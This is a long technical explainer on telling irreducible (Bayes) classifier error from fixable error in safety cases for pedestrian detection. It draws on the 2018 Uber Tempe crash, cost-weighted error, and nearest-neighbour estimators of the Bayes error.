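# Telling irreducible model errors from fixable ones in safety assurance

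## What counts as an irreducible error, and what a safety case needs to know

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as an image, to one of a fixed set of classes. Some mistakes are unavoidable for any classifier because the input does not determine the right answer. Statisticians call the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach on a task the Bayes error. Any error above this rate is reducible, meaning that better data, models or training could remove it. The difference matters in safety assurance, the work of showing that a system is safe enough to use, because a developer who declares a system finished has to account for its residual failures, the ones that remain. Researchers cannot measure the Bayes error directly on real tasks, so they estimate it from nearest neighbours in the data, the overlap between classes or repeated labels.

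A fatal crash shows how easily fixable and irreducible errors can be confused. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in autonomous mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The next day the city's police chief, Sylvia Moir, said it would have been "difficult to avoid this collision in any kind of mode", human or autonomous, because Herzberg had come out of the shadows (Fortune, 2018). The forward-camera video seems to support this, since Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact.

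The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, found from the car's logs that the radar had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and the lidar, a laser scanner, 0.4 seconds later. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, switching back and forth. It never labelled her a pedestrian because it was not designed to account for jaywalkers. Each time it changed the label, it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict her path. Investigators who went to the site at the same hour found the visibility considerably better than the video suggests. According to *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018* (Beene and Levin, 2019), Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have identified her and started braking more than four seconds before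 impact. Volvo, which built the car, simulated the factory-fitted emergency braking that Uber's system had switched off. In the simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variants of Herzberg's path and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

Whether an error is unavoidable always depends on the inputs and labels available. The miss may well have been unavoidable for a classifier that had only the camera frame from three seconds before impact, but it was fixable for a system that also had lidar and radar.

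### The Bayes error

In a task with two classes, pedestrian and no pedestrian, each image x has a class probability η(x), the probability that a pedestrian is really there. This is the share of occasions with a person in the scene, out of all those on which the system would receive exactly this image. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) uses the same symbol, though the BER in its title is the balanced error rate, a different measure. A dataset usually records only a hard label for each image, one class or the other. A soft label is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates η(x), for example the share of annotators who chose "pedestrian".

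If η(x) were known, the best policy would be obvious: always give the more probable class. That answer is still wrong with probability 1 minus the larger class probability. *Probabilistic Consistency in Machine Learning and Its Connection to Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) calls this the pointwise irreducible uncertainty, and ties it to the chosen input space. Averaging it over all inputs, each weighted by how often it occurs, gives the Bayes error:

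Bayes error = E[1 − max_c p(c | x)]

Here p(c | x) is the probability of class c given input x, and E is the average. With two classes, the quantity inside the brackets is the smaller of η(x) and 1 − η(x). *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) gives the formula in this form and covers raising the Bayes error on purpose, so that nobody can train a good model on protected data.

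Suppose, to put numbers on it, that a night-time camera could only ever deliver three different images.

| Image | Share of inputs | η(x) | Best answer | Chance it is wrong | Contribution to Bayes error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lit road, apparently empty | 60% | 0.01 | No pedestrian | 0.01 | 0.6% |
| Upright figure in the headlights | 30% | 0.95 | Pedestrian | 0.05 | 1.5% |
| Dark smudge | 10% | 0.60 | Pedestrian | 0.40 | 4.0% |

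The Bayes error is the sum of the last column, 6.1%. About two thirds of it comes from the smudges, which make up a tenth of the inputs.

Suppose a model gives the best answer for the first two images but answers "no pedestrian" for the smudge. It is wrong on 60% of smudges, compared with 40% for the best possible classifier, so its error rate is 8.1%, of which 2.0 percentage points are reducible. Every pedestrian it misses in a smudge is a fixable failure, even though the best classifier also makes errors on smudges. A failure on a hard input is unavoidable only if the model gave the answer that the best classifier would have given.

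Switching the answer for smudges to "pedestrian" removes misses on 6% of all inputs but adds false alarms on 4%. The error rate weights a miss and a false alarm equally, which hardly anyone designing a car would do. That is one reason to decide how much weight each kind of error should get before estimating anything.

### Where the rest of the error comes from

The reducible error has two parts. Developers choose a type of model, say a neural network of a certain size and layout, and then train one instance of it. The best model of that type may fall short of the best possible classifier, and the shortfall is the approximation error. Training may then fail to arrive at that best model, which adds the estimation error. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) gives the algebra, which amounts to adding and subtracting the error of the best model of the chosen type:

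model's error = Bayes error + approximation error + estimation error

In the smudge example, the same 2.0 points could be either kind of error. If the model can only compare an image's brightness with a single cutoff, and figures in headlights are brighter than the empty road while smudges are darker, then no cutoff can put the figures and smudges in one class and the empty road in the other. The best cutoff misclassifies the smudges, so the 2.0 points are approximation error, which more data would not reduce.

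Suppose instead that a flexible model can treat each image separately, but its training data contains only five smudges. Pedestrians are present in 60% of smudges overall, but there is roughly a one in three chance that they are present in fewer than half of those five. A model fitted to such a sample predicts "no pedestrian" for smudges, and the 2.0 points are then estimation error. With 101 smudges, the chance of the wrong majority drops to about 2%.

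Reducing approximation error takes a larger or different architecture, and reducing estimation error takes more data or better training. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) similarly links each error to a stage of development. Model construction reduces the approximation error, and model training reduces the estimation error. The paper places the Bayes error at the start of a project, when developers decide whether to use a neural network and assemble the dataset. Later work on the model does not reduce the Bayes error, and although another sensor would, it would also change the task.

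The two repairs can conflict. A richer type of model usually has a smaller approximation error but, for a fixed amount of data, a larger estimation error, because it has more ways to fit chance patterns in the sample. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) derives a similar three-term split for predicting numbers instead of classes, where larger model spaces shrink the middle term and the last term comes from estimating the model from data. *Statistical Learning Theory* uses the statistical terms "bias" and "variance" as synonyms for approximation and estimation error, but *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) warns that the two pairs are similar, not identical. Approximation and estimation error are the safer terms for assurance because they add up exactly to the gap between the model's error and the Bayes error.

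The Tempe software is the example most like the brightness cutoff. Its design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, so giving the same design more driving data would probably not have helped much.

### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Its top-level claim might be, for example, that a pedestrian detector is safe enough for night driving on a certain route at up to 45 mph. The argument breaks that claim into smaller ones until evidence, such as test results, can support each one directly. Zhao and colleagues' main measure is the probability that the system fails on a randomly chosen demand. For a classifier, this is the error rate with every input weighted by how often it occurs in operation. They also hold that all development work on a safety-critical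 network should aim to bring the approximation and estimation errors to zero. A developer who writes that the remaining misses are unavoidable is in effect claiming that both errors are already zero.

That claim can show that more work on the model would be wasted, but not that the misses are tolerable, because a pedestrian whom no classifier could have detected is hurt just as badly. If the Bayes error alone is too high for the intended use, the remedy is to use another sensor, lower the speed or not drive at night.

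### What the bounds allow

The Bayes classifier needs the true class distributions, and *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (2025) notes that these are rarely known in real problems. *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (2021) gets round this by building synthetic versions of standard image datasets, whose distributions are known because the researchers made them, and finds some modern models very close to the optimum there. On a real road the best anyone can hope for is a range. Write e for the model's error rate, and suppose that the Bayes error lies between a lower bound L and an upper bound U. Then

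e − U ≤ reducible error ≤ e − L

With e at 8.1%, L at 3% and U at 7%, between 1.1 and 5.1 points are reducible.

To call the residual failures unavoidable, a developer has to show that the right-hand end is close to zero. L must be close to e, and it must be valid, meaning that the Bayes error lies above it. With a lower bound of 3%, most of the 8.1% could still be fixable. The claim cannot be supported for this model, because the true Bayes error is 6.1% and no valid lower bound can exceed it.

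Showing that errors are fixable takes much less evidence than showing that they are irreducible. No classifier can beat the Bayes error, so the error rate of any better model is an upper bound on it, and finding that bound requires no theory of the task. If a rival model reaches 6.5% on the same task, at least 1.6 of the 8.1 points are reducible. The only complication is sampling noise. If each model is tested on its own 1,000 fresh images, the standard error of the difference is about 1.2 points, so a gap of 1.6 could be due to chance. With 10,000 images each, the standard error is under 0.4 points, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

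Uber's replay with revised software and Volvo's simulation are weaker evidence of this kind for Tempe. Both replay a single crash with hindsight, so they yield no error rate, and both companies were describing their own products. Neither is needed to support the narrower point that the sensors had delivered enough to act on, because the radar and lidar detections are in the log.

By contrast, when an improved model does no better, that does not show that the remaining errors are irreducible. The lower bound stays where it was, because it applies to every possible classifier, including those nobody has built. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is examining nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which Tesla's camera-only driver assistance met glare, dust or other poor visibility. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility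 Conditions* (2026), Tesla's own analysis is that an update to the software that detects impaired camera vision might have affected three of the nine. This hedged finding is some evidence that those three were fixable, but no evidence that the other six were unavoidable. In July, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla to assess for each crash whether a different update, to the way the cameras' signal is processed, would have improved detection. It also asked for all material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us".

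Zero is always a valid lower bound on irreducible error, but it isn't useful. Any bound above zero requires knowledge of the class probabilities or a theorem with assumptions about the data, and an assessor can challenge either.

In most of the research, a wrong estimate of the Bayes error wastes money. Ushio and colleagues present the gap between a model and the optimum as a guide to whether further training, or a larger model, is worth its computing cost. In a safety case, the direction of the estimation error matters more than its size. Suppose the Bayes error of the smudge task is 6.1%, but someone estimates it at 7.9%. The reducible error then appears to be 0.2 points instead of 2.0, so the team stops work and the car goes on missing every pedestrian who shows up as a smudge. If the estimate is 4% instead, the team spends months trying to remove 2.1 points of error that no model can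 eliminate, and perhaps puts off buying the second sensor that would have helped. But the hazard stays on the list of open problems, whereas an overestimate would have taken it off.

Overestimates are also hard to catch. An estimate of 9% would be obviously wrong, because the model's error is already lower. But no one would know that an estimate of 7.9% was too high until someone trained a model with a lower error, and a team that believed the estimate would have no reason to try.

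## Fixing the inputs, labels, conditions and costs before estimating

The Bayes error, E[1 − max_c p(c | x)], depends on four choices: what the input x contains, what the classes c stand for, which mix of situations the average E covers, and the cost of each kind of mistake. The cost is easy to overlook because it has no symbol in the formula, which counts every mistake as one. Changing any of these choices can change the Bayes error, so nobody can check a developer's claim that a failure is irreducible unless the developer states all four.

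### Inputs

Suppose that 10% of a car's night-time images fit a person and a post equally well, and that the other 90% are unambiguous. Any classifier is wrong on half of the ambiguous images, so the Bayes error is 0.10 × 0.5, or 5%. People are warm and posts usually aren't, so in this idealised example adding a thermal camera resolves every ambiguous case. The Bayes error drops to zero, although nothing about the road has changed. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the same effect with two classes that overlap on one feature but separate when a second is added.

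An extra input can never raise the Bayes error, because a classifier can ignore it. Compressing the input can never lower the error, because any classifier that works on a shrunken image could have started from the full image and shrunk it first. This applies to cropping, downsampling and embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a pretrained network turns images. Ushio and colleagues cite CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs. People checked the class of each photograph at its original size, and the makers then shrank the photographs, which made the classes much more uncertain.

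It is a mistake to estimate the limit for the version of the input a model uses and then report it as the sensor's limit. Suppose the Bayes error is 5% for the camera's original night images, and shrinking them makes another 4% of them ambiguous, which raises it to 7%. Reporting 7% as the camera's limit would overstate it by 2 points, which larger images would remove. It is safer to define the input as everything the system could have read at the moment of decision, including earlier frames. In the Tempe crash, a limit computed only from the data that the software had kept would have made a design flaw look like a limit of the sensors.

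The rule about extra inputs applies to the average over all images, and an extra input can still increase the uncertainty for a particular image. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating uncertainty estimates, describes measuring additional features as a way to reduce uncertainty by reformulating the problem, but the reformulated problem can have hard cases of its own. Suppose that 2% of the images that appear to show an empty road contain a person. With the ordinary camera alone, the best answer is "no pedestrian", which is wrong 2% of the time. Suppose also that a thermal camera shows a warm patch in 3% of these images, and that two thirds of the patches are people and the rest are deer. The best answer for a warm patch is then "pedestrian", and the overall error falls from 2% to 1%. But the estimated risk of a mistake on an image with a warm patch rises from 2% to 33%. The classifier actually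 does better on these images than before, because its old answer was wrong on 67% of them, but the ordinary camera gave no way to tell them apart from the rest.

### Labels

Harm depends on whether a person was on the road, but a dataset often records only whether an annotator said there was one. Predicting the true state and predicting the annotator's answer are different tasks with different Bayes errors.

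Suppose every image in a dataset shows clearly whether a pedestrian is present, but hurried annotators each give a wrong answer at random 10% of the time. Treating the share of votes for each class as the class probability gives a Bayes error of about 10%, when the Bayes error for the true state is zero. The disagreement comes from poor labelling, and using this estimate in a safety case would excuse failures that a better model could avoid. Labels can also make the Bayes error look too low. If all annotators answer "no pedestrian" for every dark smudge, although 60% of the smudges contain one, their votes suggest a Bayes error of zero, but even the best classifier would be wrong on 40% of them.

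An image can remain ambiguous even after we know what it shows. A frame from two seconds later may prove that a particular smudge was a person, but the class probability covers every occasion on which the camera would produce that same smudge. Good labels therefore draw on more information than the model receives, such as later frames, lidar or an in-person check, while the model's input stays unchanged.

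In some tasks there is no fact behind the label. *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* (Inoshita, 2026) defines the meaning of an emotional expression as the distribution of labels that a population of annotators would give it under a fixed protocol. Part of the uncertainty about that distribution shrinks as more annotators answer, and part persists however many do. The persistent disagreement is part of what the model is supposed to predict. In pedestrian detection, disagreement among annotators is not part of the target, because whether a pedestrian is present is a matter of fact.

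The estimate of irreducible error also depends on the list of classes. Suppose an image clearly shows a person, but they are equally likely to be walking or cycling. The chance of error on that image is 50% if pedestrians and cyclists are separate classes, and zero if there is one class for people. If the car should brake in the same way for both, confusing them is harmless. Counting that confusion as error raises the apparent irreducible error, so real misses could be mistaken for unavoidable ones.

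### Operating conditions

The same camera and model can be at their limit by day and well short of it by night.

| Conditions | Share of images | Model's error | Bayes error | Reducible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 90% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0 points |
| Night | 10% | 8.0% | 5.0% | 3.0 points |
| All | 100% | 0.98% | 0.68% | 0.3 points |

A developer who reports only the bottom row can truthfully say that the model is within a third of a point of the best possible, even though 3 of every 8 errors at night, when people are hardest to see, are fixable.

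Conditions also affect the class probabilities. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an image shows a pedestrian equal the initial odds multiplied by how much more often roads with pedestrians produce such an image than roads without them. The dark smudge in the earlier example had a class probability of 0.60, or odds of 1.5. On a rural road where the initial odds are a tenth as high, the same smudge has odds of 0.15 and a class probability of about 0.13. The best answer changes to "no pedestrian", and the chance that it is wrong drops from 40% to 13%. This happens even though the camera is no better, and the best classifier now misses every pedestrian who appears as a smudge. A Bayes error estimated on one route therefore can't be assumed to hold on another, even with the same camera.

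### Costs

The rural road shows why the plain error rate is a poor guide when the dangerous cases are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images (1%) contain a pedestrian. In 9,780 images the road is visibly empty. Another 20 show a clear figure, which is always a pedestrian. The remaining 200 show a faint shape, which is a pedestrian in 80 cases. The last column of the table counts a miss as 100 units and a false alarm as 1.

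| When the classifier answers "pedestrian" | Misses | False alarms | Error rate | Balanced error rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100 | 0 | 1.0% | 50% | 10,000 |
| Clear figures only | 80 | 0 | 0.8% | 40% | 8,000 |
| Clear figures and faint shapes | 0 | 120 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 120 |

The Bayes error is 0.8%, and the classifier that achieves it misses 80 of the 100 pedestrians. A program that never reports a pedestrian has an error rate within 0.2 percentage points of that. The classifier that detects all 100 pedestrians has the highest error rate of the three.

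The remedy is to put a price on each kind of mistake. Let C_miss be the cost of a miss and C_alarm the cost of a false alarm. For an image with class probability η(x), answering "no pedestrian" costs C_miss η(x) on average, and answering "pedestrian" costs C_alarm (1 − η(x)). The best classifier gives the cheaper answer every time:

cost-weighted Bayes error = E[min{C_miss η(x), C_alarm (1 − η(x))}]

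With both costs equal to 1, this is the ordinary Bayes error. "Pedestrian" is the better answer whenever η(x) exceeds C_alarm / (C_miss + C_alarm). That threshold is one half when the costs are equal and about 1% when C_miss is 100 times C_alarm, so a faint shape's class probability of 40% is far above the second threshold. The lowest achievable cost in the example is 120 units per 10,000 images, or 0.012 per image.

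*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) extends methods for estimating the Bayes error from soft labels so that they work at thresholds other than one half. It applies them to fairness between groups of people, where the threshold depends on the data and the method must estimate it too. A safety case with agreed costs does not need to estimate the threshold.

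Agreeing on costs is awkward, because it means writing down how many false alarms are as bad as one missed pedestrian. The balanced error rate, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, seems to avoid the question. Ushio and colleagues derive its optimum, writing θ for the share of positives, here the images with a pedestrian:

optimal balanced error rate = E[½ min{η(x)/θ, (1 − η(x))/(1 − θ)}]

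In the example, only the faint shapes contribute to the balanced error rate, giving 0.02 × ½ × 0.6/0.99 ≈ 0.6%, as shown in the bottom row. The balanced error rate is the cost-weighted formula with a cost of 1/(2θ) for a miss and 1/(2(1 − θ)) for a false alarm. A miss therefore counts 99 times as much as a false alarm when 1% of cases are positive, but only 9 times as much when 10% are. Hardly anyone would choose to make missing a pedestrian count for less as pedestrians become more common. The balanced error rate is a reasonable check when nobody will commit to costs, but stated costs are better.

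Ushio and colleagues also treat the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a classifier gives a random positive image a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. For two images x and x′ drawn independently,

optimal AUC = 1 − E[min{η(x)(1 − η(x′)), η(x′)(1 − η(x))}] / (2θ(1 − θ))

In the example, the AUC is 0.995. That is high, but the AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a detector with the best possible AUC could still answer "pedestrian" only for clear figures and miss 80 people in 100.

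Rare positives also make the optimal balanced error rate and the optimal AUC harder to estimate. Both require θ, the proportion of positives, as well as the true soft labels, while the Bayes error requires only the soft labels. When θ has to be estimated from the same n soft labels, Ushio and colleagues prove an error margin proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)n). At 1% positives, this margin is about five times as wide as with equal classes, so the same guarantee requires about 25 times as many images.

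### Chance or lack of knowledge

Much of the research on irreducible error distinguishes aleatoric (or aleatory) uncertainty, which comes from chance, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili may give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary can resolve only the question about the word. In these terms, the Bayes error is aleatoric and the reducible error is epistemic.

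Researchers disagree about whether the distinction between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty belongs to the world or to how someone chooses to describe it. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, an influential paper on engineering risk, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) tie it to the description. They call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a refined model, and aleatory otherwise. Even a coin toss fits this account, because anyone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance, as *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the same point about noise, which a richer model can sometimes resolve by tracking more variables.

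The ICLR blog post *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* applies the argument to chatbots, which can ask the user follow-up questions. On Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's view, uncertainty about the right answer is epistemic while the chatbot can still ask, and becomes aleatory when it decides to stop asking. If it then finds another useful question, the uncertainty becomes epistemic again.

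Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, take the opposing view that aleatory uncertainty is a property of the structure and epistemic uncertainty belongs to the observer. For example, the wind on a building varies whatever anyone knows about it, while the engineer's statistics of the wind improve with data. Li and colleagues warn that mixing the two can bias a reliability analysis. The warning is sound, but their view is hard to defend when an engineer can take more measurements. They count random variation in material strength as aleatory. An engineer who has to accept beams untested cannot reduce that uncertainty, but one who can load-test each beam before using it can remove much of it, even though the beams are the same.

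For a safety case, the dispute matters much less once the developer has fixed the inputs, labels, conditions and costs, because the Bayes error then does not depend on what anyone believes. But the developer still makes those four choices, and here Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's account is more useful to an assessor because it explains how an honest developer can mistake reducible errors for irreducible ones. A developer who has never considered a thermal camera, for example, foresees no way to reduce the misses and so calls them irreducible.

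The term "aleatoric uncertainty" can mislead too. Some researchers define it as the error left in the best model of the chosen type, given unlimited data, as the ICLR Blogposts article documents. By that definition, the 2.0 points that the brightness cutoff lost on smudges would count as irreducible, although a different type of model would remove them. Hüllermeier and Waegeman classify such a shortfall as epistemic, which agrees with the definition of the Bayes error.

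Collecting more data of the same kind is a poor test of whether a model's error is reducible. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a toy problem. All the training data comes from place A, where the labels are coin flips. The model has to predict a label at place B, where a hidden switch determines the label. However much data arrives from A, the prediction for B stays at even odds, but a single observation at B would reveal the label. A team that saw no improvement as its dataset grew might conclude that it had reached the Bayes error, which is zero at B. Young therefore distinguishes epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data removes from epistemic uncertainty that only data from elsewhere removes. Even including a small share of data from B does little at first, because if one example in 10,000 comes from there, the next thousand examples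 will probably include none.

*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty "a modeling decision about where to stop refining". It adds a third kind, ontological uncertainty, about whether the variables, categories and type of model are adequate. The Tempe software's model was inadequate in this way because it did not allow for jaywalkers.

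*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" cannot cover everything researchers use them for, which includes a model's own doubt, its accuracy and the scatter in the data. The paper starts from a decision and its possible losses, and defines uncertainty as the loss a decision-maker expects after choosing the action that is best according to its beliefs. It follows common usage in calling that action "Bayes optimal", but a model with false beliefs can be Bayes optimal and still perform badly. An assessor who finds the phrase in a safety case should check whether it refers to the model's beliefs or to the true class probabilities. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026), a response to the paper, includes a bias term in its measure of risk to compare beliefs with reality.

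Analysts in other safety fields have wondered whether they need to distinguish irreducible from reducible uncertainty. A review of guidance on earthquake hazards from the National Academies Press raises the question because the amount of epistemic (reducible) uncertainty depends on which models the analysts select. In a reactor-safety report, PNNL, a United States national laboratory, set out to test whether a study's conclusions would change if its uncertainties were classified differently. A car developer could run the same test by moving a disputed group of misses from "irreducible" to "fixable" and checking whether the argument for stopping development still holds.

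Another reason the answer matters, according to Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, is that a lack of knowledge can make failures happen together. Suppose a detector has a 10% chance of missing a certain pedestrian, and two cars with the same software drive past. If the misses are independent, the probability that both cars miss the pedestrian is 1%. If the 10% is instead the chance that the training data never covered people dressed like that, either both cars miss the pedestrian or neither does, so the probability that both miss is 10%.

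## Estimating the limit from nearest neighbours

Calculating the Bayes error requires the class probability η(x) of every image, but a camera hardly ever delivers exactly the same image twice, so nobody can count how often a pedestrian was there when it did. Nearest-neighbour methods get round this by treating the most similar image in the dataset as if it were a second copy. The basic procedure has four steps:

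1. Turn each input into an embedding, or keep the raw pixels if the images are very simple.
2. Split the labelled examples into a large reference set and a smaller held-out set.
3. Give each held-out example the label of the closest reference example, and count how often this label is wrong. Call that error rate r.
4. Convert r into a lower and an upper bound on the Bayes error.

The conversion relies on a theorem that Thomas Cover and Peter Hart published in 1967.

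### The Cover–Hart bounds

Suppose the reference set is unlimited. The closest reference image to x is then practically identical to x and has the same class probability η, so the two labels are like two tosses of the same biased coin. The neighbour's label is wrong if x contains a pedestrian and the neighbour doesn't, which has probability η(1 − η), or if the neighbour contains one and x doesn't, which has the same probability. Averaging over all images gives

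r = E[2η(1 − η)]

This is the rate at which two independent labels of the same input would disagree (Gottschling, Gawlikowski and Caprio, 2026, *Deterministic Bounds on Accuracy and Stability of Metric-Space Regression and Classification*).

Both r and the Bayes error B can be written in terms of m, the smaller of η and 1 − η. The Bayes error B is the average of m. The larger of the two probabilities is 1 − m, so r = E[2m(1 − m)].

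The upper bound holds because m is never more than one half. That makes 2(1 − m) at least 1, so 2m(1 − m) is at least m for every image, and r is at least B.

For the lower bound, expand the formula to r = 2E[m] − 2E[m²]. The average of a square is never less than the square of the average, so r is at most 2B − 2B². Solving for B gives

(1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2 ≤ B ≤ r

If r is 10%, the square root is 0.894, and the Bayes error lies between 5.3% and 10%.

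Both extremes are possible. If the best classifier has a 5.3% chance of being wrong on every image, r is 10% and the Bayes error is 5.3%. If 80% of images are perfectly clear and the other 20% are equally likely to have either label, r is again 10%, because two labels of an unclear image disagree half the time, but the Bayes error is also 10%. A model with a 10% error rate has 4.7 percentage points of reducible error in the first case and none in the second. Measuring r more precisely cannot distinguish the two cases, because r is the same in both.

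With C classes, two independent labels agree on class c with probability p_c², so they disagree with probability 1 − Σp_c². For a given m, disagreement is highest when the less likely classes share m equally, which gives 2m − m²·C/(C − 1). The same averaging and solving then leads to

r / (1 + √(1 − C·r/(C − 1))) ≤ B ≤ r

For two classes, this is equivalent to the earlier formula. With ten classes and r at 10%, the lower bound is 5.1%. When r is small, the lower bound is close to half of r for any number of classes.

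That factor of two matters in a safety case. In the smudge task from the first section, r would be 8.8% with unlimited data, giving bounds of 4.6% and 8.8%. The model's error rate is 8.1%, so anything from zero to 3.5 points could be reducible. The true figure is 2.0 points, but the bounds are too wide for a developer to show that the model is finished or for an assessor to show that it isn't.

The factor of two also holds only when a miss and a false alarm count equally. In the earlier example of 10,000 images, 80 of the 200 faint shapes were pedestrians, and a miss counted 100 times as much as a false alarm. A classifier that copies the neighbour's label labels a random 60% of these shapes "no pedestrian". It misses 48 pedestrians and raises 48 false alarms, for a total loss of 4,848 units. The lowest achievable loss is 120 units, about a fortieth of that, so half the neighbour classifier's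 loss is not a valid lower bound.

### Using more neighbours

Instead of copying one label, a classifier can take a majority vote among the k closest reference examples. With unlimited data, the vote's error rate falls towards the Bayes error as k grows. For two classes and more than two neighbours, Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee*, give a lower bound equal to the vote's error rate divided by 1 + √(1/k). For the smudge task, where the Bayes error is 6.1%, unlimited data would give these bounds:

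| Neighbours | Lower bound | Upper bound (error rate of the vote) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 4.4% | 7.0% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 6.8% |
| 99 | 5.6% | 6.1% |

The last row would be useful to an assessor because it shows that at least 2.0 of the model's 8.1 points are reducible. But it requires each held-out image to have 99 practically identical reference images. In a real dataset, the 99th closest image may show something quite different.

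For three or more classes, Renggli and colleagues knew of no equally strong bound that uses several neighbours. In the FeeBee paper, they instead put the error rate of the vote among the k nearest neighbours into the single-neighbour formula, which makes the lower bound looser. As k grows, the vote's error rate approaches the Bayes error, but the formula still cuts that rate nearly in half.

A variant that Pierre Devijver published in 1985 takes the k examples closest to a point and calculates the share of pairs among them whose labels differ. If four of five neighbours show a pedestrian and one doesn't, four of the ten possible pairs disagree, so the local estimate of r is 40%. Each point contributes ten comparisons instead of one, which reduces the noise. The average over all points then goes into the Cover–Hart formula as r. The variant still needs neighbours with nearly the same class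 probability, and this condition is harder to meet with five neighbours than with one.

Leave-one-out estimation compares each example with all the others, so it needs no separate held-out set. This takes more computing time, and the FeeBee paper describes the approach as typically infeasible in practice. In driving data, consecutive video frames are nearly identical and almost always have the same label. A frame's nearest neighbour is therefore usually the next frame, and r comes out too low even if the scene is ambiguous. Excluding neighbours from the same drive prevents this.

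### When the neighbours are too far away

All of these lower bounds assume unlimited data. Apart from sampling noise, the upper bound holds however small the dataset is, because r is the error rate of a real classifier.

With limited data, the closest reference image x′ may have a different class probability from x. The chance that its label is wrong is then

η(x)(1 − η(x′)) + (1 − η(x))η(x′)

Suppose every image in a task shows clearly whether a pedestrian is present, so the Bayes error is zero. The nearest neighbour of an image of a man in a dark coat at dusk could still be an image of an empty road at dusk. Then η(x) is 1 and η(x′) is 0, so the neighbour's label is certain to be wrong. If this happens for 12% of the held-out images, the formula gives a "lower bound" of 6.4%. A developer whose model has the same error rate could then claim that it cannot be improved, although all its errors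 are fixable.

*Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* tested leave-one-out estimates on simulated two-class data with known Bayes errors between 1% and 49%, using whichever odd number of neighbours up to 199 gave the lowest error rate. In one scenario, with 20 features and 1,000 examples per class, the central 95% of the "lower bounds" ranged from 5.0 points above the true Bayes error to 9.6 points below it. Sampling chance accounts for only part of this spread, since the best possible classifier's error rate on samples of the same size was within about two points of the truth. The paper acknowledges that the lower bound holds only with unlimited data and treats it as just another estimate.

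More data brings the neighbours closer, but the benefit shrinks quickly as the number of features grows. A neighbour classifier's error rate exceeds its unlimited-data value by an amount that falls roughly as n^(−2/d), where n is the number of examples and d the number of features, according to *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML* (Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020). Halving this excess takes twice as much data with two features and about 1,000 times as much with 20. The simulations in *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* also needed at least 1,000 examples per class to get 95% of estimates within a range of 5 points, and 2,500 with only four features.

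Gottschling and colleagues calculate bounds directly for a finite dataset, so they don't need unlimited data. They treat inputs within a chosen distance of each other as possibly the same input, and measure ambiguity by how much their labels differ. The bounds depend on the distance measure and the thresholds, and they apply to an enlarged dataset built for the calculation, not to the conditions in which a system will operate. An assessor should ask where the thresholds came from. Gottschling and colleagues based theirs on measurement noise where they knew it.

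### The choice of embedding

Comparing raw pixels is a poor way to find similar images. Two photographs of the same pedestrian can differ in almost every pixel if one is slightly darker, while a pedestrian and an empty road in the same light may match nearly everywhere. A good embedding places images with similar content close together, so the estimate needs fewer examples. The FeeBee paper, by Renggli and colleagues, adds known amounts of label noise to a dataset and scores how far an estimate falls outside the range that must contain the resulting Bayes error. A score of 0 is ideal, and random guessing scores 1. On CIFAR-10, lower bounds from a single neighbour scored 0.46 with raw pixels and 0.05 with the best embedding. The raw-pixel estimates were consistently too high.

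But an embedding can also discard information and, like any compression of the input, raise the Bayes error. In the paper on feasibility studies, Renggli and colleagues combine these effects in one equation:

estimate = Bayes error + information lost + finite-data excess − looseness of the bound

Suppose the Bayes error is 5%, and the embedding loses information that raises it to 6%. The Cover–Hart formula falls 2 points short of that 6%, but limited data adds 2.5 points to the estimate. The resulting "lower bound" is 6.5%, which is above the true Bayes error. None of these three effects can be measured in practice, so nobody can correct for them.

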